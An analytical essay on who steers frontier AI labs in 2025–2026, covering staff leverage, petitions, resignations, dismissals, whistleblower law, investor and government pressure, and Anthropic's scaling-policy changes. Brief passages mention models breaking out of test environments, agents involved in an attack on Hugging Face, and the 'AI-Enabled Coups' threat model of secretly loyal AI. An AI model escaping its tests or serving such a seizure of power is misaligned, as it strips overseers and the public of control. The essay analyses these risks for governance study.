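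Managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the person making it might leave. But if leaving is very easy, people may leave instead of complaining. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the state railway had lost business to lorries. The customers who cared most about service, and would have protested loudest, switched first. The railway's managers could rely on public money, so the lost fares did not force them to improve.

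### Why researchers have leverage

A good AI researcher can leave or object more easily than most employees. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers were then earning $5 million a year or more. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that bidding later in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

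Suppose, with invented numbers, that five researchers would resign over a decision, each departure would delay the next model by a week, and each week of delay would cost the lab $200 million. Losing all five would cost $1 billion. A lab that cared only about money would drop a $25 million political donation to keep them, but not a release worth $5 billion. If its managers thought each researcher only 40% likely to leave, they would expect to lose $400 million. Staff will therefore probably win more often on matters that cost the lab little.

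### What weakens it

Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, so an employee earns them gradually and loses any unvested shares if she leaves. Someone with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years gives up about $83,000 for each month she leaves early. Vested shares, however, help her afford to leave. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of elite researchers, so unvested shares probably restrain ordinary engineers more.

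Confidentiality terms limit what staff can say. A researcher may be free to call a model dangerous in public but not to publish the test results that convinced her. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and that they could lose their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

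The Brookings commentary accepts that a single employee probably could not stop a release, because executives control the budget and others will replace those who resign.

Hirschman's railway problem affects labs too, since the most dissatisfied staff tend to leave first. In 2024 OpenAI lost Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led its work on controlling superintelligence, as well as the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger. Leike complained as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI lost a senior critic to a competitor when he moved to Anthropic.

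Staff who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman wrote about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. A lab's safety team could end up in the same position if executives always listen to its objections and then go ahead anyway.

### OpenAI's politics and Brockman's donation

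In October 2026 Curi reported that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives and shaping policy at the leading labs. At Anthropic they had complicated a deal with the Pentagon, much as Google's staff had objected to Project Maven, a military contract, in 2018. At OpenAI, staff said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

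OpenAI explained the change differently. A spokesperson told Curi that debate inside the company was good, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it was advancing. People close to the companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable after safety incidents and a political backlash, and wanted to shape the rules. All three explanations may be partly right, but they are hard to separate because the technology was advancing while the backlash and the staff's complaints grew.

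A political donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a clearer test of staff influence. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it supports candidates who favour the AI industry. It had announced that Brockman and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Staff criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

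*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports from internal messages that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a draft blog post on 1 June 2026. OpenAI then declared publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff that the couple had given $25 million and had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The public found out on 30 September.

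OpenAI's explanation about its technology fits this case poorly, because Brockman wrote his message in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face. His own words suggest that the staff were the reason. But I wouldn't give staff all the credit. The second payment, due by the end of March, was already late when Kwon showed staff the draft, and Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

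Staff pressure may have turned a delay into a refusal. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

The concession cost OpenAI nothing, since the company treats the gift as the couple's private act, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Leading the Future also kept the first $25 million, as well as $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Even so, staff achieved more by embarrassing one donor than they could have by donating. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, and the cancelled gift was up to 125 times as large. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations put them on the same side as the company's main competitor.

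### The petition to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories later numbered 1,171. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, counted 394 from OpenAI, about a third.

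OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, but this was hardly a victory of staff over management, since Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory also signed it. Employees who wanted a slowdown and executives who wanted rules that would also bind their rivals could support the same text because it did not ask any lab to stop first. OpenAI again gave a technological explanation, saying it expected AI to speed up its own development so much that the world would at some point have to control the pace, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before, gave both staff and executives another reason to act.

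The limits of staff influence are clearer at Meta. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but Zuckerberg argued on the same day that it was more dangerous to warn of doom and centralise control. Zuckerberg has enough shareholder votes to ignore his researchers, though he still needs them to stay.

The petition may have mattered most to the people who signed it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped create "common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. A researcher who worries alone may keep quiet, but she can object more safely once she knows hundreds of colleagues agree and that her managers know it too. Amodei also used the petition's term "pacing" in the title of his September essay. The OpenAI employee Jasmine Wang had coined the term, according to the letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni.

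### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and criticised both companies in a series of posts on X on 8 September. He wrote that they were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Five days later the count was 169 million, 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

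Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Giving up that money made it harder to accuse him of acting for gain. His colleagues' response was more unusual. *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026) describes a large number of messages inside the company. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Executives can't easily dismiss this as the complaint of a disgruntled former employee, because it came from the person they have put in charge of the problem.

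Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. His case for building rests on a prediction about what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. Coxon could reject that prediction and accept everything else, so paddo goes too far in concluding that the two men never disagreed about the facts.

It is hard to show that the resignation changed what Anthropic did. Before Coxon left, the company had paused some evaluations because its models had broken out of test environments, and had said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Coxon may have affected the timing of Amodei's September essay, and he certainly made it more awkward to stay silent. He did not get what he wanted, and in November he was speaking to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

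### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

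OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

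Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In their letter of 8 October, they denied leaking concerns to The Information about monitoring the Astra model.

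OpenAI probably didn't dismiss the three for dissent alone, since hundreds of its staff had signed the petition and the company had endorsed it. The three also had more opportunity than most to break rules about sensitive information, because the investigation and the work with METR involved a lot of it. But the same facts are consistent with OpenAI wanting less contact between its safety staff and outsiders. Without the evidence behind OpenAI's accusation, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

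The effect on other staff is the same either way. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if people can now be dismissed for conduct that was normal last month, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, and Forlini reports that they feared OpenAI would use the case to limit outside auditors' access. OpenAI lets researchers share many opinions on X, but these are less useful to an auditor than the information the company protects.

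### What the law protects

Californian employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so a dismissed researcher needs a law that forbids dismissal for that particular reason. The most relevant law is SB 53, in force since January 2026, which bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

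The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. METR is none of these, so SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is right. Coxon worked on pretraining and spoke to the public, so an employee who did the same without resigning might not be protected either.

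Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. A researcher could use it if she thought the company had misled investors about a model. It would not help her if the company had described the model's danger accurately and continued developing it. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

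British whistleblower law covers more subjects, including dangers to anyone's health or safety. Google DeepMind's London staff can claim protection for reporting such a danger, though the conditions are stricter if they go to the press. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of serious AI dangers even where a company had broken no law, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

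### What happens as AI does more of the work

Researchers have leverage because they are scarce, but the labs are trying to automate their work. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 share-listing documents that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In a separate post, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Engineers are less replaceable than the first figure suggests, because they still decide what to build and review the results. The second figure is more relevant to researchers' leverage, though it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

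In the earlier example, five resignations would have cost the lab $1 billion. If AI could do 80% of the work of those who left, the resignations would cost it only $200 million. The threat of them would still be enough to stop a $25 million donation, but no longer a $500 million contract.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar follow this logic much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and those others could refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could remove this check, and the leaders of an AI company would be among the first able to use it. Applied to a lab, the argument has four steps:

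1. The lab builds AI that can do its research and most of its other skilled work.
2. Its leaders no longer need much cooperation from staff, so threats to resign lose their force.
3. The leaders decide whom the AI obeys, and could make it loyal to themselves, perhaps secretly.
4. Few people see what the AI is doing, so few are in a position to object or warn anyone.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain why a lab might automate its research even if nobody there wanted more power. Researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers, and the company that automates them first may pull further ahead of its rivals. It may then prefer to keep its best models for itself, and could accumulate power without outsiders noticing. The paper, which Balesni co-wrote before he joined OpenAI, recommends rules on who may use a lab's strongest internal models, a board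 to oversee that use, and regular disclosure to selected staff and government agencies.

Automating most of a lab's research may give more leverage to the staff who do the rest. Suppose a lab automates 90% of the work of 1,000 researchers and keeps 100 people for the remaining tasks, and that nothing can proceed without them. Losing ten of them would slow the lab by 10%, while losing ten of the original 1,000 would have slowed it by 1%. But the other 900 would have lost their influence, and the lab's leaders could choose the 100 partly for their loyalty. Those 100 would also lose their leverage if AI learned to do their work.

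Safety researchers may keep their influence longer than other staff, since a lab that cannot trust its models needs people to check them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed its own investigators and METR to find out what its agents had done. This work gives them influence only if executives want to know the answer, or if a regulator or customer insists on it.

Another reply is that AI systems could refuse to help. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to refuse to take part in one, even if Anthropic makes the request. Davidson and his co-authors also favour training models to refuse. However, whoever controls the training can remove the refusal or build a special model without it, so outsiders would need to inspect the models a lab uses internally as well as those it sells.

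Staff who expect to become less necessary have a reason to bargain for formal rights now. The Brookings commentary suggests an elected staff representative on the board, or works councils that advise executives. Anthropic's employees can already vote on limited matters through Class E shares. Rights like these do not depend on how scarce researchers are, but only current employees hold them, and management decides who stays employed.

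## How far do money, rivals and governments decide instead?

Even if a lab's founders, directors and staff all agreed about what to build, they would still need chips, electricity and money on a scale that few can supply. They would also have to keep up with rivals and satisfy governments. Who leads the lab hardly matters if these needs leave it only one way to survive.

The labs' histories give this argument some force. OpenAI began as a charity and took Microsoft's money within four years. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety, but by November 2026 their own company had committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, by Zinner's account of the final prospectus. That included $30 billion for Microsoft's cloud service, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026.

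### Why labs with different founders might grow alike

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory behind this argument, resource dependence, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organisation has to get resources from outsiders, and this gives them power over it. Their power depends on how badly the organisation needs the resource, how freely they can decide who gets it, and how hard it would be to find elsewhere.

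Suppose one supplier provides 40% of a lab's computing power, but the lab could replace three quarters of that within a year. If it lost the supplier, the lab would lose only 10% of its computing power in the long run. A second supplier provides just 15% but has more leverage, because it uses a chip that nobody else makes.

Managers can reduce an outsider's power by buying from several suppliers, signing long contracts or lobbying. But Pfeffer and Salancik thought managers affect results less than people assume, and organisations sometimes replace a chief executive mainly to show outsiders that something has changed.

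In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three other reasons why organisations grow alike. Laws and powerful partners can force them to. When nobody knows what works, they copy whoever seems successful. Professionals who trained together and move between employers take the same ideas with them. All three are plausible for AI labs, which face the same new laws, work on a problem nobody has solved and hire one another's researchers.

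Both theories predict that labs with different founders will converge, but they allow different exceptions. If a lab's direction depends on who provides its resources, a lab with its own source of money can stay different, as Meta could while advertising paid for free models. If labs converge through imitation, they will copy one another even when no supplier or customer asks them to. If leaders set the direction instead, labs under the same pressure will respond differently, each in line with its founder's earlier statements.

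### How suppliers exert influence without votes

Seven technology companies bought non-voting shares when Anthropic listed, and five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner explains that their contracts give them rights that their shares do not. The contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent.

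The chipmaker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as its chips reached Anthropic and went into use. AMD paid $2.5 billion at the listing, and the rest still depends on those milestones. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money towards the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Terms like these give Anthropic a reason to install more chips sooner, whatever it trains on them, so they probably affect the pace of development more than they affect what its models may do.

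Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in its value would cost Amazon nearly $15 billion on its 14.6% stake, so Amazon would hesitate to withhold chips.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that contracts like these rest on the assumption that Anthropic will never stop. The figures support a weaker claim. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, or $1.4 billion a week, and Anthropic owes this whether or not it is training anything. But during a pause it would keep selling its existing models, which brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1.3 billion a week before other costs. The share sales also added about $117 billion to the $131 billion Anthropic already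 had.

Anthropic could therefore afford to stop training new models for a year. But it can probably pay the other $830 billion or so only if its revenue keeps growing, and customers might switch to a rival with a better model during the pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause is a good test of how much outside pressure matters, because the same founders made it and withdrew it.

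In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Staff would test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used to train it quadrupled. If the model was close to the next level and the protections for that level were not ready, they would stop training. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

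Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed much looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, describes how the exception grew. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

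On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its serious competitors can show that they have contained the risk and it cannot. It kept its existing protections and added public safety goals and regular risk reports. If a report justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals create anyway, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, keeps the same reasoning about rivals.

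Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to provide the protections the strongest models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training.

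Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Anthropic's president, gives less weight to outside pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) attributes the revision mainly to flaws in the original design. He writes that finding a model dangerous could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause, which created enormous pressure to find that it was not. He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also writes that the policy always contained language about dropping key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This description is generous, because the 2023 text mentioned only an extreme emergency.

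Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund object more specifically that actually pausing would give a credible warning that the danger was serious, whereas publishing a worrying risk report and then releasing the model would not. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for binding rules. They still came to accept most of the changes, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

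*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* attributes each weakening of the policy to money, because each came at a higher valuation than the last, from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. This is weak evidence, since the valuation was rising quickly throughout and a revision made for any reason would have come at a higher one.

The founders' beliefs alone cannot explain the change, since the same people were in charge in 2023 and 2026. Competition had grown, and the later safeguards had turned out to be harder than the company hoped. But Anthropic could still choose how to respond. Amodei thought a careful lab had to stay at the front, while a founder who cared more about giving a credible warning might have kept the promise. Nobody has shown that an investor or supplier asked Anthropic to drop the promise.

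Imitation explains the policy's spread better than it explains its revision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents by law. In its own policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will now copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new reports.

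### A delay that no rule required

In October, Anthropic described its proposals for pacing AI development to prospective investors in its share-listing documents. As Mowshowitz reads them, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would adopt its other proposals only if the whole industry did. He thinks Anthropic was understating its willingness to pay for safety, which would be understandable in a document written to sell shares.

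Five weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic nonetheless announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. Amodei warned that the delay could be longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No rule appears to have required the delay. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate.

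This was a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised. OpenAI had also halted some of its training that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by waiting. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence that shareholders don't always punish caution. They may have thought that a serious security failure would cost them more than losing six weeks of sales.

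### The dispute with the Pentagon

Within days of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the American government, for which it was already doing military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so four labs with very different founders initially had the same military customer.

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The government wanted unrestricted use, and talks collapsed in late February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

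Anthropic lost its $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. By April it could not win Defense Department contracts, and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. The contractors could still use it for other work, and Anthropic could still serve other agencies, MeriTalk reports.

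The company challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. She found no support in the law for the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential adversary in this way, as SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports. On 27 August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
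- In Washington, Anthropic challenged a parallel designation under a 2018 law on federal purchasing, which Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, describes. In April the appeals court declined to suspend it, though the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that the majority thought balancing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

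The second designation therefore still stands. Even so, the refusal now looks cheaper than it did in February. $200 million is about one day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that the dispute strengthened its reputation with businesses that want an AI they can trust.

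Resource dependence can explain some of this. Anthropic needed its researchers and business customers more than it needed the Pentagon, and many of them approved of the refusal. But its leaders still took a serious risk, because they could not have known in February that customers would stay or that any judge would take their side.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the same customer for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said that its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The two labs named similar limits but differed over what contract wording they would accept and how much they would risk for it.

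Anthropic had far less choice in June, when the government acted as a regulator. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. It released newer versions of both in November.

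According to the same essay, Amazon's chief executive had brought the White House evidence of a way around the models' safeguards, and at least five other companies had contacted senior officials. If so, an investor with no vote on general matters helped get a model withdrawn, which ordinary shareholders could not have done by voting. The government's evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much Amazon's report mattered.

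### Which decisions still depend on the founders?

Anthropic's leaders gave up one commitment that was bad for business and defended another in the same week, likely because keeping each would hurt the business in a different way. Refusing two military uses lost Anthropic a customer it could replace, but did not stop it from training its next model. A long pause would have risked the lead it relies on to attract customers, researchers and capital, and that risk would have grown every week.

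Differences between founders should therefore show most in decisions about whom to serve and on what terms, such as Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China. They can also show in whether a lab publishes its weights, if it has another source of income. Labs are more likely to converge on how much computing power they buy, how much outside money they raise and how fast they train. They also converge on safety paperwork, though the version that others copied was written by one company's leaders. The two main cases both come from Anthropic, so this pattern may not hold as well at other labs.

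A harder test could come in January. If Anthropic extended its delay while OpenAI or Google released a stronger model, it would be accepting the kind of disadvantage it had said no lab should have to bear alone. Pressure from investors and rivals could not easily explain that decision.

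## How do other technology firms settle the same conflict?

Frontier labs are few and mostly young, so much of the evidence about how these conflicts end comes from older technology companies. At some, managers gave in to their staff. At others, managers paid dissenters to leave, a new leader imposed a different direction, or the founders arranged voting rights so that shareholders could not overrule them.

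### Google's concession over Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Reporters revealed the contract the following March. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to withdraw, according to SiliconANGLE (2018), and nearly a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, Google's cloud chief, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had played down the contract as a $9 million job while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year.

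Even the larger figure was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue, so Google could easily afford what its staff won. OpenAI's staff also won a concession that was easy to make when Brockman cancelled his second political donation.

The protest also led Google to adopt written principles. Fortune (2018) reported that in April Greene had promised staff that Google would take on no more work like Maven until it had ethical principles. In them, Google pledged not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that broke internationally accepted norms. It also said it would seek more military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The wording did not cover general-purpose models, even if an army uses them to choose targets, because injuring people is not their main purpose.

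Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead the global competition to develop it. The new principles call for weighing benefits against risks and respecting widely accepted principles of international law, but they no longer list forbidden uses. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held most of Alphabet's votes in both 2018 and 2025, so a change of control cannot explain the reversal. Because the pledge was company policy, managers could rewrite it without asking the staff who had won it.

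In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before Google confirmed it, and the total later reached about 1,000, but this time Google kept the contract.

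One reason is that the protest was smaller. In 2026, 1,000 people signed, about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, compared with 4,000 in 2018, almost 5% of a much smaller workforce. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The former employee also said that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal.

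Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it stood to lose one customer's business, but by April 2026 its leaders had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors for rejecting similar terms. Fear of the same treatment probably mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Google had allowed itself to do this work a year before Anthropic's dispute.

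Access to senior people did not help Alex Turner much when he tried to prevent Google's contract with the Pentagon. Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months on the effort. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts taking his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signatory to a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google signed the contract anyway.

### Paying dissenters to leave

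Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, tried to end an argument over politics at work by paying those who disagreed to leave. In September 2020 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, asked staff to keep politics out of the workplace, apparently in response to a walkout over the company's stance on Black Lives Matter. He offered four to six months' pay to anyone who preferred to go. About 60 people, or 5% of the staff, accepted (Roberts, 2020, *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy*).

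Basecamp, a small software company, announced a similar ban in April 2021 and lost far more of its staff. Its founders discussed the policy with employees at a meeting that left several in tears. Platformer's *How Basecamp blew up* reported that within hours at least 20 of the 57 employees (35%) said they would take a buyout. The head of strategy, who had worked there for nearly 18 years, resigned after the company suspended him over what he said at the meeting. Jason Fried, the chief executive, apologised for the experience but kept the policy, according to HR Dive.

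The payments were similar, so they do not explain why Basecamp lost seven times as large a share of its staff. The painful meeting is a better explanation. Everyone in a company of 57 also knows who is leaving, and each departure makes staying less attractive.

A buyout removes moderately unhappy employees as well as the angriest ones. An employee might dislike a new policy as much as losing three months' pay, while changing jobs would be as bad for her as losing five. She stays and complains. If the company offers her four months' pay to go, leaving becomes only as bad as losing one month's pay, so she takes the money. Those who remain agree with the policy, don't much care, or would find it hard to get another job.

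At a frontier lab, who left would matter more than how many. Suppose 5% of a lab's 5,000 employees took a buyout. If 100 of those 250 people came from a safety team of 300, the lab would lose a third of the people best able to tell its leaders that they were wrong, and some would probably join competitors.

Armstrong and Fried were also trying to stop arguments they considered separate from their companies' products. A lab could likewise ban talk of elections, but it could hardly ban talk of whether its next model is dangerous, because many of its staff are employed to work on that question.

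### Changing the leader at Microsoft and Twitter

When Satya Nadella became Microsoft's chief executive in February 2014, he kept most of the staff but changed which employees' aims took priority. Under his predecessor, Steve Ballmer, the company had often protected Windows at the expense of its other products, and Ballmer had once called the free operating system Linux a cancer. Nadella, who had run the cloud business, released Office for Apple's iPad within two months of taking over and later welcomed Linux onto Microsoft's servers.

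Some of this began before Nadella took over. Under Ballmer, Microsoft had developed the iPad version and scrapped a system of ranking employees against one another, which many blamed for the company's infighting. The Nokia phone business is better evidence of Nadella's own influence. Ballmer had agreed to buy it for about $7 billion, and Nadella wrote in *Hit Refresh* (2017) that he had voted against the purchase in an internal poll. In 2015 he wrote off $7.6 billion on the deal and cut 7,800 jobs, mostly in phones. He made his vote public only after the purchase had failed, but the write-off and job cuts are consistent with it.

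Microsoft's directors were free to choose a new leader because each share carried one vote and no founder held a majority. In August 2013, a week after chief executive Steve Ballmer announced that he would retire, Microsoft offered a board seat to ValueAct, an investment fund that was pressing for change, even though the fund owned less than 1% of the company. A fund with 1% of Meta could not threaten Mark Zuckerberg in the same way, because he controls a majority of the votes.

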